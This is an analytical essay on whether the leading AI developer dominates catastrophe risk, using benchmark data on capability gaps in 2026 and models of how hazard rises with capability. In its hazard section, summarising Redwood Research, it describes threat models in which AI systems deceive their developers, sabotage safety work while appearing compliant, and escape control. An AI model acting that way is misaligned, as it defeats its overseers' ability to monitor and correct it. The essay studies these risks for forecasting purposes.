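# How the Spread of AI Capabilities Affects Whether the Leading System Dominates Catastrophe Risk

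## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Companies in several countries are developing advanced artificial intelligence, and some of their systems are more capable than others. Many researchers think such systems could one day cause a catastrophe, either because people use them to do mass harm or because the systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop them. Forecasts of this danger often focus on the leading developer. The scenario *AI 2027*, for example, centres on a fictional company called OpenBrain and places the other developers three to nine months behind it. Forecasters who take this approach assume that the leading system dominates the risk, so that if they get the leader right, they can mostly leave the others out. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends largely on how far apart the competing systems are in capability.

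### Two fields of five developers

Two hypothetical fields have five developers each. In the wide field, the leader is two years ahead of its nearest rival. In the tight field, all five are within three months of one another. In this example, every system must go through eighteen months of dangerous development, with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over that whole period. The danger is the same in every month, and each developer's risk is independent of the others'. A forecaster who models only the top system will put the risk at 10 percent in both fields.

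In the wide field, this is a good forecast for two years, because the leader leaves the dangerous stretch six months before anyone else enters it. It also holds in the long run if the leader uses its finished system to keep the others from causing a catastrophe. In the tight field, all five developers are in the dangerous stretch together. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, so the risk is 41 percent. Even if the first developer to finish could end the danger immediately, the other four would already have been through at least fifteen of their eighteen months, and the risk would still be at least about 37 percent.

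However, a forecaster cannot choose a method from the size of the lead alone. Without the proviso about the wide field, the four followers go through the same eighteen months in later years with the same 10 percent risk each, so the total rises to 41 percent there too. The long lead then delays the followers' risk, which may help if safety methods improve, but does not remove it. In the tight field, the 41 percent total can be too high. If all five developers rely on the same faulty safety method and would fail in the same circumstances, five systems are hardly more dangerous than one, and the leader-only figure of 10 percent is about right.

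The danger is also unlikely to be the same every month. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) uses an illustrative scenario in which three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of eighteen months. If the tight field follows that timing, all four followers are exactly three months behind, and the winner ends the danger at once, the risk is about 19 percent, because even a three-month lead keeps the followers from reaching the most dangerous months.

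*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a 2025 essay by a member of the scenario's team, briefly argues for focusing on the leader. The best downloadable models were then a year or two behind the leading companies' systems, and in the scenario AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a year or two. When the leading systems pass human level, the downloadable ones are only somewhat better than the best of 2025 and cannot hold the leaders in check. These downloadable models are the wide field, and for them the reasoning seems sound as far as it goes. It does not cover OpenBrain's commercial rivals, because a developer three to nine months behind is going through the roughly year-long transition at the same time as the leader.

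The disagreement over which field to expect predates the present companies' systems. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could improve itself so fast that one project would get far ahead of the rest of the world, and they later published the exchange as a book. Dai and Crowley record in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that the two argued the matter again in person in June 2011. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the winner's position a decisive strategic advantage. A participant in KatjaGrace's reading group on the book defined the term as an advantage sufficient for world domination (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014). Later writers turned to slower transitions. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) disputed the view, for which its proponents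 often cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that in a gradual transition there will always be rivals only slightly weaker than the frontrunner.

### Three meanings of dominance

"The leader dominates the risk" can mean at least three things. It can be a claim about origin, that if a catastrophe comes, the leader's system will probably be the cause. It can be a claim about effect, that making the leader's system safe would remove most of the risk. Or it can be a claim about control, that what happens to the leader determines what happens to everyone. People who defend one of these claims can easily end up asserting another, but a case with only two developers is enough to show that the claims differ.

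Suppose the leader reaches a dangerous level of capability first, and its system has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it does not cause one, the follower reaches the same level later, and its system also has a 50 percent chance of causing one. The total risk is 75 percent. The leader's system accounts for 50 of those 75 percentage points, or two thirds, so the leader dominates by origin. But making the leader's system perfectly safe would lower the total by only 25 points, because the follower's system would still cause a catastrophe in half of the cases in which the leader's would have.

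If a leader that comes through safely instead stops the follower from continuing, the total risk is 50 percent. All of that risk comes from the leader, a safe leader would remove all of it, and the leader's outcome determines everyone's. Most arguments for modelling only the leader appear to be based on this case.

A different change separates control from both of the others. Suppose the leader's system is harmless, and the follower's system is certain to cause a catastrophe unless the leader completes a defence in time, which it has an 80 percent chance of doing. The leader causes none of the remaining 20 percent risk, and further work on the safety of its system would not reduce that risk. Yet whether the catastrophe happens depends entirely on whether the leader finishes its defence in time.

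| Case | Total risk | Leader's system causes | A safe leader removes | Risk after the leader succeeds / fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower carries on regardless | 75% | 50 points | 25 points | 50% / 100% |
| Successful leader stops the follower | 50% | 50 points | 50 points | 0% / 100% |
| Harmless leader, ruinous follower | 20% | 0 points | 0 points | 0% / 100% |

The leader's effect on catastrophe risk can also exceed the share of the risk that originates with it. If a thief copies the leader's model and the copy causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe originates with the thief, but a safer model at the leader would have prevented it.

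The gap between origin and effect also appears in fuller calculations. In Gan's scenario, two rivals race at full speed and the total risk is 80 percent, of which 67 points originate with the leader and 13 with the follower. Gan warns against reading this split as marginal effects, so restraining the leader would not necessarily remove most of the risk. One policy he tests shows why. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk lowers the leader's own catastrophe probability from 75 to 65 percent when the calculation ignores the follower. With the follower racing, the same ceiling raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in the process, when capability is high and each month is dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up. The leader's share falls to 49 points, while the follower's grows to 47.

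Other kinds of restraint do better in the same scenario. A twelve-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, lowers the total from 80 to 29 percent. The effect therefore depends on exactly what the leader does and cannot be inferred from the origin figures. All these numbers assume that the danger ends when the first developer finishes. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, taking several from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present the results as estimates of the real risk.

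Rivals may also respond to what the leader does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies, where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three hope to win. When one company alone slows to the pace that would be best for the three together, the other two slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds all three. A claim about effect therefore needs to specify whether rivals adjust or carry on as before.

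Most politics normally proceeds without anyone in control. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a gradual transition in which competition among companies and states settles the outcome, with many chances to influence events but "no real locus of control". Writers on the subject call an outcome single-leader, or unipolar, when one developer, state or AI system ends up with enough power to decide the future, and many-power, or multipolar, when several remain able to check one another. These terms describe where the process ends. A close race may still end with one dominant power, and a catastrophe can start with any one of many powers, so a forecaster cannot tell where the danger came from by counting the powers at the end.

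### Takeoff, hazard and two kinds of catastrophe

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models under human direction, attributes much of the apparent dispute over when general AI will arrive to differing definitions. It adds that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions when they agree on definitions. Defining terms will not settle whether the leading system dominates catastrophe risk either, but some terms must be defined before anyone can calculate anything.

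Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to surpassing human experts in every field. Gan starts it with a system that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends it with one that outperforms human scientists in all domains. He measures progress between these points with a capability index from 0 to 1. Other writers choose different start and end points, so their figures for the length of takeoff may not describe the same period.

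The hazard is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month, if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a total risk of about 11 percent. The total is slightly less than 12 percent because each month adds to the risk only if no catastrophe happened in the months before it.

The catastrophe could be a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop them, or misuse, in which people use an AI system to cause mass harm. The type of catastrophe affects how useful it is to track the leading system. Gan models loss of control and assumes that a more capable system is both more likely to pursue goals its developers did not intend and better able to escape their control, which suggests that the most capable systems pose the most risk. Misuse requires only a system good enough for the purpose, in the hands of somebody who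 wants to do harm, so a follower's model that anyone can download may matter more than a better one behind a company's safeguards. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* leaves open whether an early bioterrorist might get a small boost from a "marginal model", although the scenario it discusses is mainly about the leader.

### Months behind and capability behind

Three measures describe how far a follower trails the leader, and they can move in different directions. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current capability. The capability gap is the difference between the two on a capability scale at a given date. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped improving now.

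A given lag in months corresponds to a fixed gap in capability only if progress runs at a constant speed. Progress would probably accelerate during a takeoff, because better systems speed up the research that produces the next ones. In Gan's scenario, the leader takes about fifteen months to cover the first half of the capability index and only about three to cover the second. A follower six months behind trails by 0.06 on the index when the leader's takeoff begins. If the follower stayed exactly six months behind, Gan's formula for the leader's path implies that the gap would grow about twelvefold, to about 0.7, by the time the leader finished.

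Catch-up time differs from both. Gan's follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing. At first, most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, meaning knowledge it gets from the leader through publication, imitation, staff moves or theft. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

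A joint pause can make the lead appear to grow, shrink or stay the same, depending on which of the three measures is used. Suppose that both developers halt capability research for a year while their stock of computing hardware keeps growing. The capability gap stays the same. The calendar lag rises by definition from six months to eighteen, because the leader passed the follower's level six months before the pause and the pause adds another twelve. Catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 in Gan's calculation, because a follower that broke the pause would have more hardware to catch up with.

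A forecaster needs the capability gap to compare how dangerous two systems are today, because that comparison depends on their capabilities. Judging whether the leader can do something before the follower arrives requires a length of time instead, and the calendar lag will often be the wrong one to use.

### The steps of the estimate

With these terms an estimate of the leader's importance can proceed in the following order:

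1. Measure the spread of capabilities at one date, both as lags in months and as gaps on a scale.
2. Estimate how the hazard rises with capability, separately for loss of control and for misuse.
3. Add up the hazards of all the systems at that date, allowing for failures that share a cause.
4. Project the lead through the takeoff, as the leader accelerates and diffusion pulls the followers along.
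5. Decide when the danger ends: when the first developer completes its takeoff, or only when each has completed its own.
6. Divide the risk over the whole takeoff between the leader's system and the followers' systems, and work out separately what a safer leader would change.
7. Allow for the way competition alters developers' speed and caution, then repeat the earlier steps with the altered behaviour.

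## Measuring how far apart the systems are

To measure the spread of capabilities on a given date, a forecaster chooses a scale that covers all the systems, lists each developer's best system, and subtracts each system's score from the leader's. Dividing these differences by the best score's monthly rise converts them to months. The results depend heavily on the scale and on what the developers have chosen to release.

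### How the Epoch index works

A single test can rarely measure differences across the whole range of models. If it is easy enough for weaker models to answer some questions correctly, stronger models tend to score near 100 percent, even when their abilities differ widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoids much of this problem in its Epoch Capabilities Index by combining many tests, or benchmarks. The index uses 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

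The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. If enough students sat both of two papers, their results show which paper was harder, and the examiners can then place everyone on one scale. Epoch does the same with AI models and benchmarks. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a statistical fit estimates the capability of every model, the difficulty of every benchmark and a slope for every benchmark, all at the same time. The three are related by a formula:

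expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. The same gap in capability can therefore produce very different gaps in test scores, which is the main reason not to measure a lead by scores on a single benchmark.

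Epoch uses only benchmark scores in the fit, not release dates, developers or computing power. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, and it gives each estimate a 90 percent interval. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

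In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the score. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task that AI agents could complete half the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR. At that rate, a system with a two-point lead would complete tasks about a third longer at the same success rate.

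### Eight developers on one date

The fullest recent table comes from Epoch AI, which used scores as of 1 September 2026. The frontier, meaning the best score of any released model, had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponded to about 0.86 months of progress. The table below lists the best model from each of eight developers, and its last two columns give the lag by two methods.

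| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind | Months behind at 14 points a year | Months behind on release day, by look-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 | led |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | led |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.3–6.2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.9–5.8 |
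| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.2–8.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.2–8.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.9–7.8 |

This is much closer to the tight field of five developers described earlier than to the wide one. Anthropic and OpenAI were within a month of each other, and the other six were roughly four to six months behind, a gap similar to the one between the fictional leader and its rivals in *AI 2027*. Other developers were further back. The best model from the French company Mistral scored 142.5 on the same scale, about seventeen months behind the leader.

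The lags in the last column come from looking up when the frontier passed each model's score, which requires no conversion rate. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when Moonshot released it in July 2026. The best model of early February had scored 156.2 and the best of early March 158.6, so the frontier passed K3's score between those dates, 4.4 to 5.3 months before K3's release. The two methods mostly agree to within a month or two. They can differ because the look-up gives the lag on the day of release, while the conversion rate gives the lag on 1 September.

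The look-up works badly when the frontier moves in large jumps. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, scored 139.7. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 about four months earlier, and its o1 had scored 142.7 five weeks earlier. R1's lag could therefore be anywhere from about one month to four. The conversion gives a single figure, but it assumes that the frontier rises smoothly.

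The scores are also uncertain. The 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is about five and a half months of progress at 14 points a year, and the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9. These intervals give each model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An error in the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks would probably move both leading models in the same direction, so the gap between them may be more certain than either score. Even so, a gap of 0.8 points is too small to establish which model was ahead.

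### Later scores and the problem of the conversion rate

The leading pair changed within days. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At 14 points a year, that two-point gap is about 1.7 months. Lee also reports 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model that scored 161.1 in the table of 1 September. Old scores can move slightly because Epoch refits the whole index when it adds results, so forecasters should compare scores from the same edition.

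By November 2026 the top score had risen much further, to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts those two models at the top of the index. Epoch's trend line from September had projected about 168 for mid-November, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range.

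A developer still at GPT-6 Astra's September level of 166 would have been eight points behind the frontier. At the long-run average of 14 points a year, that gap converts to almost seven months. But Astra had been at the frontier only about two months earlier, so the developer's actual lag would have been about two months. The conversion overstates the lag when the frontier has just risen faster than average, and understates it when the frontier has stalled.

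The right rate is in dispute. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds about 15 points a year since April 2024 and about 8 before then. The difference between 14 and 15 hardly matters, but figures from inside Anthropic matter more. METR examined the company from August to October 2026, with access to the scores of unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic's models had improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 since, on Anthropic's own version of the index. At 29 points a year, the September gap of two points equals 0.8 months of progress, compared with 1.7 months at 14 points a year.

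Several facts count against adopting the higher figure outright. It describes one company, its 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace, and adding other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 times to 1.4. METR could not decide whether the lower figure is closer to the truth. If Anthropic had trailed the frontier in 2025, part of its fast progress was catching up, and 1.9 would overstate the frontier's pace. If the other developers' earlier models were more closely tuned to the benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. For a forecast that runs through a takeoff, it seems safer to keep the gap in points and convert it again at each date.

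### How often the lead changes hands

Frequent changes of leader are another sign of a close field. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports an analysis by Epoch's Jaeho Lee of how long each model stayed at the top of the index. GPT-4 led for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks. o1 has had the longest stay since then, at just over three months.

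However, these figures show how long individual models led, and a company often replaces its own leading model. Epoch's September table contains 17 record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, and in eight of those cases one OpenAI model overtook another. OpenAI held the lead for seven months from April 2025, lost it to Google for three weeks, and then held it for another six months from December. Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. For example, GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in its score.

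The number of times the lead has passed from one company to another is therefore the better figure for judging whether one developer dominates. Epoch's table shows nine such changes up to June 2026, and Globaia counts twelve up to November. This figure doesn't measure how far apart the developers are, because two can swap places often while both are far ahead of a third, as Anthropic and OpenAI were for much of 2026. But it is a reason not to treat the leader as one particular company. Whoever leads today may not lead when AI becomes most dangerous, so a forecaster who models the leader's safety practices has to consider which company will be leading then.

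### Open-weight and Chinese models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, matter especially because their developers cannot withdraw them or control who uses them. The open-weight model Kimi K3 lags by four to five months, which is a fair estimate for the best open-weight models in mid-2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

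The best open-weight models need large amounts of computing power, so fewer people can run them than can download them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor trailed the frontier by a year or less. This held on several measures, including users' votes and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The open-weight lag therefore has at least two values, and which one applies depends on whether the user has a data centre or a desktop computer.

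The second group is Chinese developers. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. Kimi K3's lag is near the short end of that range.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at 3 percent in October 2026, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The estimate uses scores from LiveBench, which tests models on questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 3 percent of the higher score.

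No fixed rule converts this percentage into a time lag. Suppose LiveBench behaved like a single benchmark in Epoch's formula. With ARC-AGI's steep slope, scores of 81.1 and 83.4 would imply a capability gap of about 0.8 index points, or less than three weeks. With WeirdML's shallower slope, the gap would be about 2 index points, or seven weeks. If the scores were 97.0 and 99.3 instead, they would still differ by 2.3 points, but the lag would be six months with ARC-AGI's slope and almost sixteen months with WeirdML's.

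For the same reason, the fall from 15 percent to 3 percent doesn't necessarily mean that China closed four fifths of the distance. Some of the fall could come from the leading scores approaching the top of the test. The gap in capability does seem to have narrowed, because Kimi K3's position on the Epoch index also shows a short lag. But only three of the top fifteen models on LiveBench were Chinese, which a comparison of each side's best model leaves out.

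### Crowded does not mean interchangeable

Leading systems with similar overall scores may still be good at different things. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses a mathematical model and data on real systems to study both how close systems are overall and whether their strengths differ. In the model, several developers divide their investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding. Each developer's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, weighted by the importance of each capability, minus the cost of its investment.

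Whether the developers end up with similar systems depends on how well each turns investment into each capability. If they are equally productive at every capability, there is a stable outcome in which they all build the same system. In one of the paper's examples, two developers are each four times as productive as the other at one of two capabilities, and each invests only in the capability it is better at. In another example, the developers' production methods are very different, but one capability has almost twice the weight of the other, and they end up with nearly identical capability profiles. So two systems with the same strengths may have been made in very different ways.

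Overall performance can converge even while these profiles remain distinct. If returns diminish, an hour of work on a capability yields more improvement for a developer that lags in it than for the leader. Raman and colleagues also examine LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service through which customers use many companies' models. They find that developers improve most in the categories where they trail and that the frontier has become more crowded, but that developers keep advantages in particular categories. Use has also spread across more developers.

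This is further support for the view that the field is close, since users' votes do not come from the benchmarks in the Epoch index. But votes only record which answers people prefer, and two models can be equally pleasant to use for everyday questions even when one is much better at attacking computer networks. The finding that separate strengths persist is probably more useful for estimating catastrophe risk, because it means a developer can be second overall but first in the capability that matters.

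### What distorts the gaps

Saturated tests hide gaps between models. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, Epoch's formula predicts 98.0 percent for a model at 164 and 98.7 percent for one at 166. This 1.7-month lead appears as less than one percentage point, which a few mislabelled questions could erase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, 99.9 percent on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Because that last score is the maximum, no later model can show a lead on ExploitBench, however much better it is. The usual signs of saturation are that several models score just below the maximum and that their ranking changes on harder problems.

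Very hard tests have the opposite effect, making a small lead look large. Near the bottom of Epoch's curve, a model that is five points ahead solves almost three times as many problems as its rival on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope. A score of 3 percent against 1 percent corresponds to a lead of only about four and a half months, and on a fifty-question test it is a difference of one problem. If the test's difficulty is exaggerating the lead, the lead will look smaller on easier tests of the same skill.

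A large gap on a new test can also appear or vanish with one release. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 percent. Anthropic's previous model, Fable 5.1, had scored 27.6 percent, so the lead appeared in one model update. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 percent, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9 percent.

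Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model the test and manages its memory. A developer can build a harness around its own model's strengths, and if a rival's model is tested on a simpler one, part of the gap between their scores comes from the harness. OpenAI reported its 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 itself, so a forecaster should check that a rival's model ran on the same harness before comparing their scores. A common harness is better for comparing developers, but each model's best score on any harness may be more relevant for judging danger, since a determined user will also give the model the best tools available.

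Composite indexes cause similar problems when their makers revise them. In early September Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and reported a 4-point gain for GPT-6 Astra over its predecessor. Within a week it had Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53 and Astra's gain at 6 points. In November Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But Globaia notes that version 5 of the index covers only the newest models, so subtracting 53 from 65 could well mix two different scales.

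Followers may also do better on tests than in general use. A developer can train its model on another model's answers, or focus on the kinds of questions in well-known benchmarks, and improve more on those benchmarks than on unfamiliar work. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the estimated lag of four or five months for those models is too short. A forecaster can check for this by comparing a model's rank on public benchmarks with its rank on benchmarks whose questions or answers are kept secret. If a follower ranks several places lower on the secret ones, its public scores probably overstate its ability. Artificial Analysis has added secret test material to its index for this reason.

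The leading systems' scores may also overstate their practical ability. Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real work from Epoch's staff, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Ranking first on the index does not show that a system can do any particular job. The measured gaps between developers would still be accurate if every developer's scores overstated its practical ability by the same amount, but that is not guaranteed.

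Unreleased models cause a different kind of error, because a public ranking compares only what companies have made available. At 14 points a year, a developer that keeps its best model in-house for three months hides 3.5 points of progress, more than the gap between the two leading models in September. If all developers waited equally long, the ranking would be out of date but the gaps would be about right, but their delays are unlikely to be equal, especially when some hold back models for safety reasons. PYMNTS reports, for instance, that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. A forecaster can look for releases that jump far above the company's previous trend, since these may reveal a lead that had existed for some time. Outside inspections such as METR's at Anthropic are better evidence, but they cover few companies, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most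 informative.

Finally, a system can lead in one dangerous field even if it trails overall. GPT-6 Astra is two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, and its 170 in mathematics is a record, but Lee finds that it trails in software engineering, with 164 to Fable's 167. Epoch calculates each field's score by re-estimating a model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these scores are good for comparing a model's strengths but unsuitable for measuring long-run progress, because Epoch scales every field to rise at the same pace as the general index.

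Cybersecurity is the clearest case. The general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a cyber version. An earlier Epoch analysis with about fifteen cyber benchmarks, summarised in jc-aiwiki (2026), placed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in April 2026 (interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). These intervals are wide, so the distance between the two systems is uncertain. But an early version of Mythos Preview has a cyber score and no general one, so a forecaster who used only the general index would have left out the system with perhaps the largest lead in the field. For misuse in particular, it makes sense to measure the spread separately for each capability that could do mass harm.

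## Estimating how danger rises with capability

A system five points behind the leader on the Epoch index could be nearly as dangerous as the leader or nearly harmless, depending on how steeply hazard rises over those five points. Nobody can measure this directly, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Forecasters therefore have to assume a relationship between capability and hazard, then compare it with indirect evidence from expert judgement, tests and incidents.

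### Three shapes for the hazard

In the formulas below, h is a system's hazard per month and c is its capability on the Epoch index. The simplest assumption is that the hazard is proportional to capability above some starting level c₀:

h = a × (c − c₀)

Danger is zero below a starting level, c₀, and rises by a fixed amount, a, with each index point above it. The formula needs a starting level because the index has no natural zero.

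If the hazard is exponential, it doubles with every fixed step of d points:

h = h₀ × 2^((c − c₀) / d)

Here h₀ is the hazard at c₀. Ten more points add little danger to a weak system and a lot to a strong one.

With a threshold, the hazard is very small until capability reaches a level T, and large from there on:

h = h_low if c < T, and h_high if c ≥ T

This would be right if a catastrophe required one particular ability that a system either has or lacks.

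The table gives a follower's hazard as a percentage of the leader's for three capability gaps, roughly those of OpenAI, Moonshot and Meta in Epoch's September table. The gaps are converted to months assuming progress of 14 points a year.

| Shape | 1 point behind (0.9 months) | 5 points behind (4.3 months) | 7 points behind (6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, leader 20 points above c₀ | 95% | 75% | 65% |
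| Exponential, doubling every 5 points | 87% | 50% | 38% |
| Exponential, doubling every 2 points | 71% | 18% | 9% |
| Threshold 3 points below the leader | 100% | almost none | almost none |
| Threshold 10 points below the leader | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the hazard is proportional, a developer four months behind is three quarters as dangerous as the leader, and leaving it out of the forecast would be a serious mistake. The fraction also depends on how far both are above the starting level. A follower five points behind would pose no danger if the leader were only five points above that level, but its hazard would be 90 percent of the leader's if the leader were fifty points above it.

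If hazard grows exponentially with capability, the ratio of the leader's hazard to a follower's depends only on the capability gap between them and the number of points it takes for hazard to double. If hazard doubles every two points, the leader is far more dangerous than any single system a few months behind, though the hazards of several followers can still be substantial in total. If hazard instead jumps at a capability threshold, the leader poses nearly all the danger until a follower crosses it too. A follower five points behind crosses a little over four months after the leader, and the two are then equally dangerous.

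Whether a hazard counts as proportional or exponential depends partly on the scale used to measure capability. Five index points correspond roughly to a doubling of task length, so a hazard that doubles every five points is exponential on the index but proportional to task length.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of cyber tasks the best models complete 80 percent of the time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. At that rate, a system four to seven months behind the leader can handle tasks 36 to 55 percent as long. If danger were proportional to task length, its hazard would be the same percentage of the leader's. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat the trend by a wide margin, so the gap may now be larger.

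Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models the threshold idea mathematically, using the theory of systems that jump suddenly from one stable state to another. In the model, the loss is zero while a fluctuating quantity stays below a critical value. Above that value, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to one where losses can be extreme. Under some conditions, the chance of an extreme loss nearly equals the chance of crossing the critical value, so a follower that crosses it is about as dangerous as the leader.

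However, those conditions require the loss to be greatest right at the threshold. In Perrier's main example, the system's distance from its safe state instead grows in proportion to the square root of its distance past the threshold, so a leader far past the threshold would be more dangerous than a follower that had just crossed it. The paper contains no data, and it leaves open whether the critical quantity is computing power, autonomy or something else.

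### Why more capable systems become riskier

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect the hazard from loss of control to rise with capability. The group studies how developers can keep control of AI systems that might be working against them.

One reason danger rises with capability is that a more capable system can do more reasoning that people cannot read. This makes it more likely to deceive its developers deliberately without their noticing or training the behaviour away. Redwood also expects future capability gains to come increasingly from sources that make deceptive aims more likely, including training by trial and error on long tasks.

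More capable systems will probably also have more opportunity to cause harm. Companies keep today's systems away from the most sensitive work and check much of their output, mainly because the systems are not good enough to be useful there. As the systems improve, companies will probably run many of them with more access and less supervision, because doing so is very productive.

Finally, a more capable system is better at sabotaging safety research or computer security while appearing to do its job, and better at escaping its developer's control. After escaping, it would still have to outcompete humanity to take over. Redwood points out that this would be hard for a weak system even if its developer were completely reckless.

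If a catastrophe requires all three factors, their effects multiply. For example, if a step up in capability raises each factor by half, the risk rises to about 3.4 times its previous level. This is a good reason to expect risk to rise more than proportionally with capability, at least while all three factors are still rising.

Redwood Research also gives rough estimates, assuming that the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. An AI system that makes AI research three times as fast carries a risk about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to 5 percent for a system that makes research ten times as fast, and to 25 percent for one that can only just automate it completely. Between the first two systems, research speed rises 3.3 times and risk rises 20 times. If a power curve connects those two points, a follower with a fivefold speed-up poses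 about 18 percent of the risk of a leader with a tenfold one.

Redwood calls these guesses very uncertain. They are totals for a level of capability, not monthly hazards, so a forecaster using them has to decide whether the danger comes from staying at a level or from advancing to it.

Capability and danger are less closely linked because developers control how much opportunity a system has to cause harm. A follower that gives a slightly weaker system unrestricted access to its computers could face a greater hazard than a leader that closely supervises a stronger one. A single curve relating danger to capability for all developers is therefore only an approximation.

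### Better safeguards and more safety knowledge

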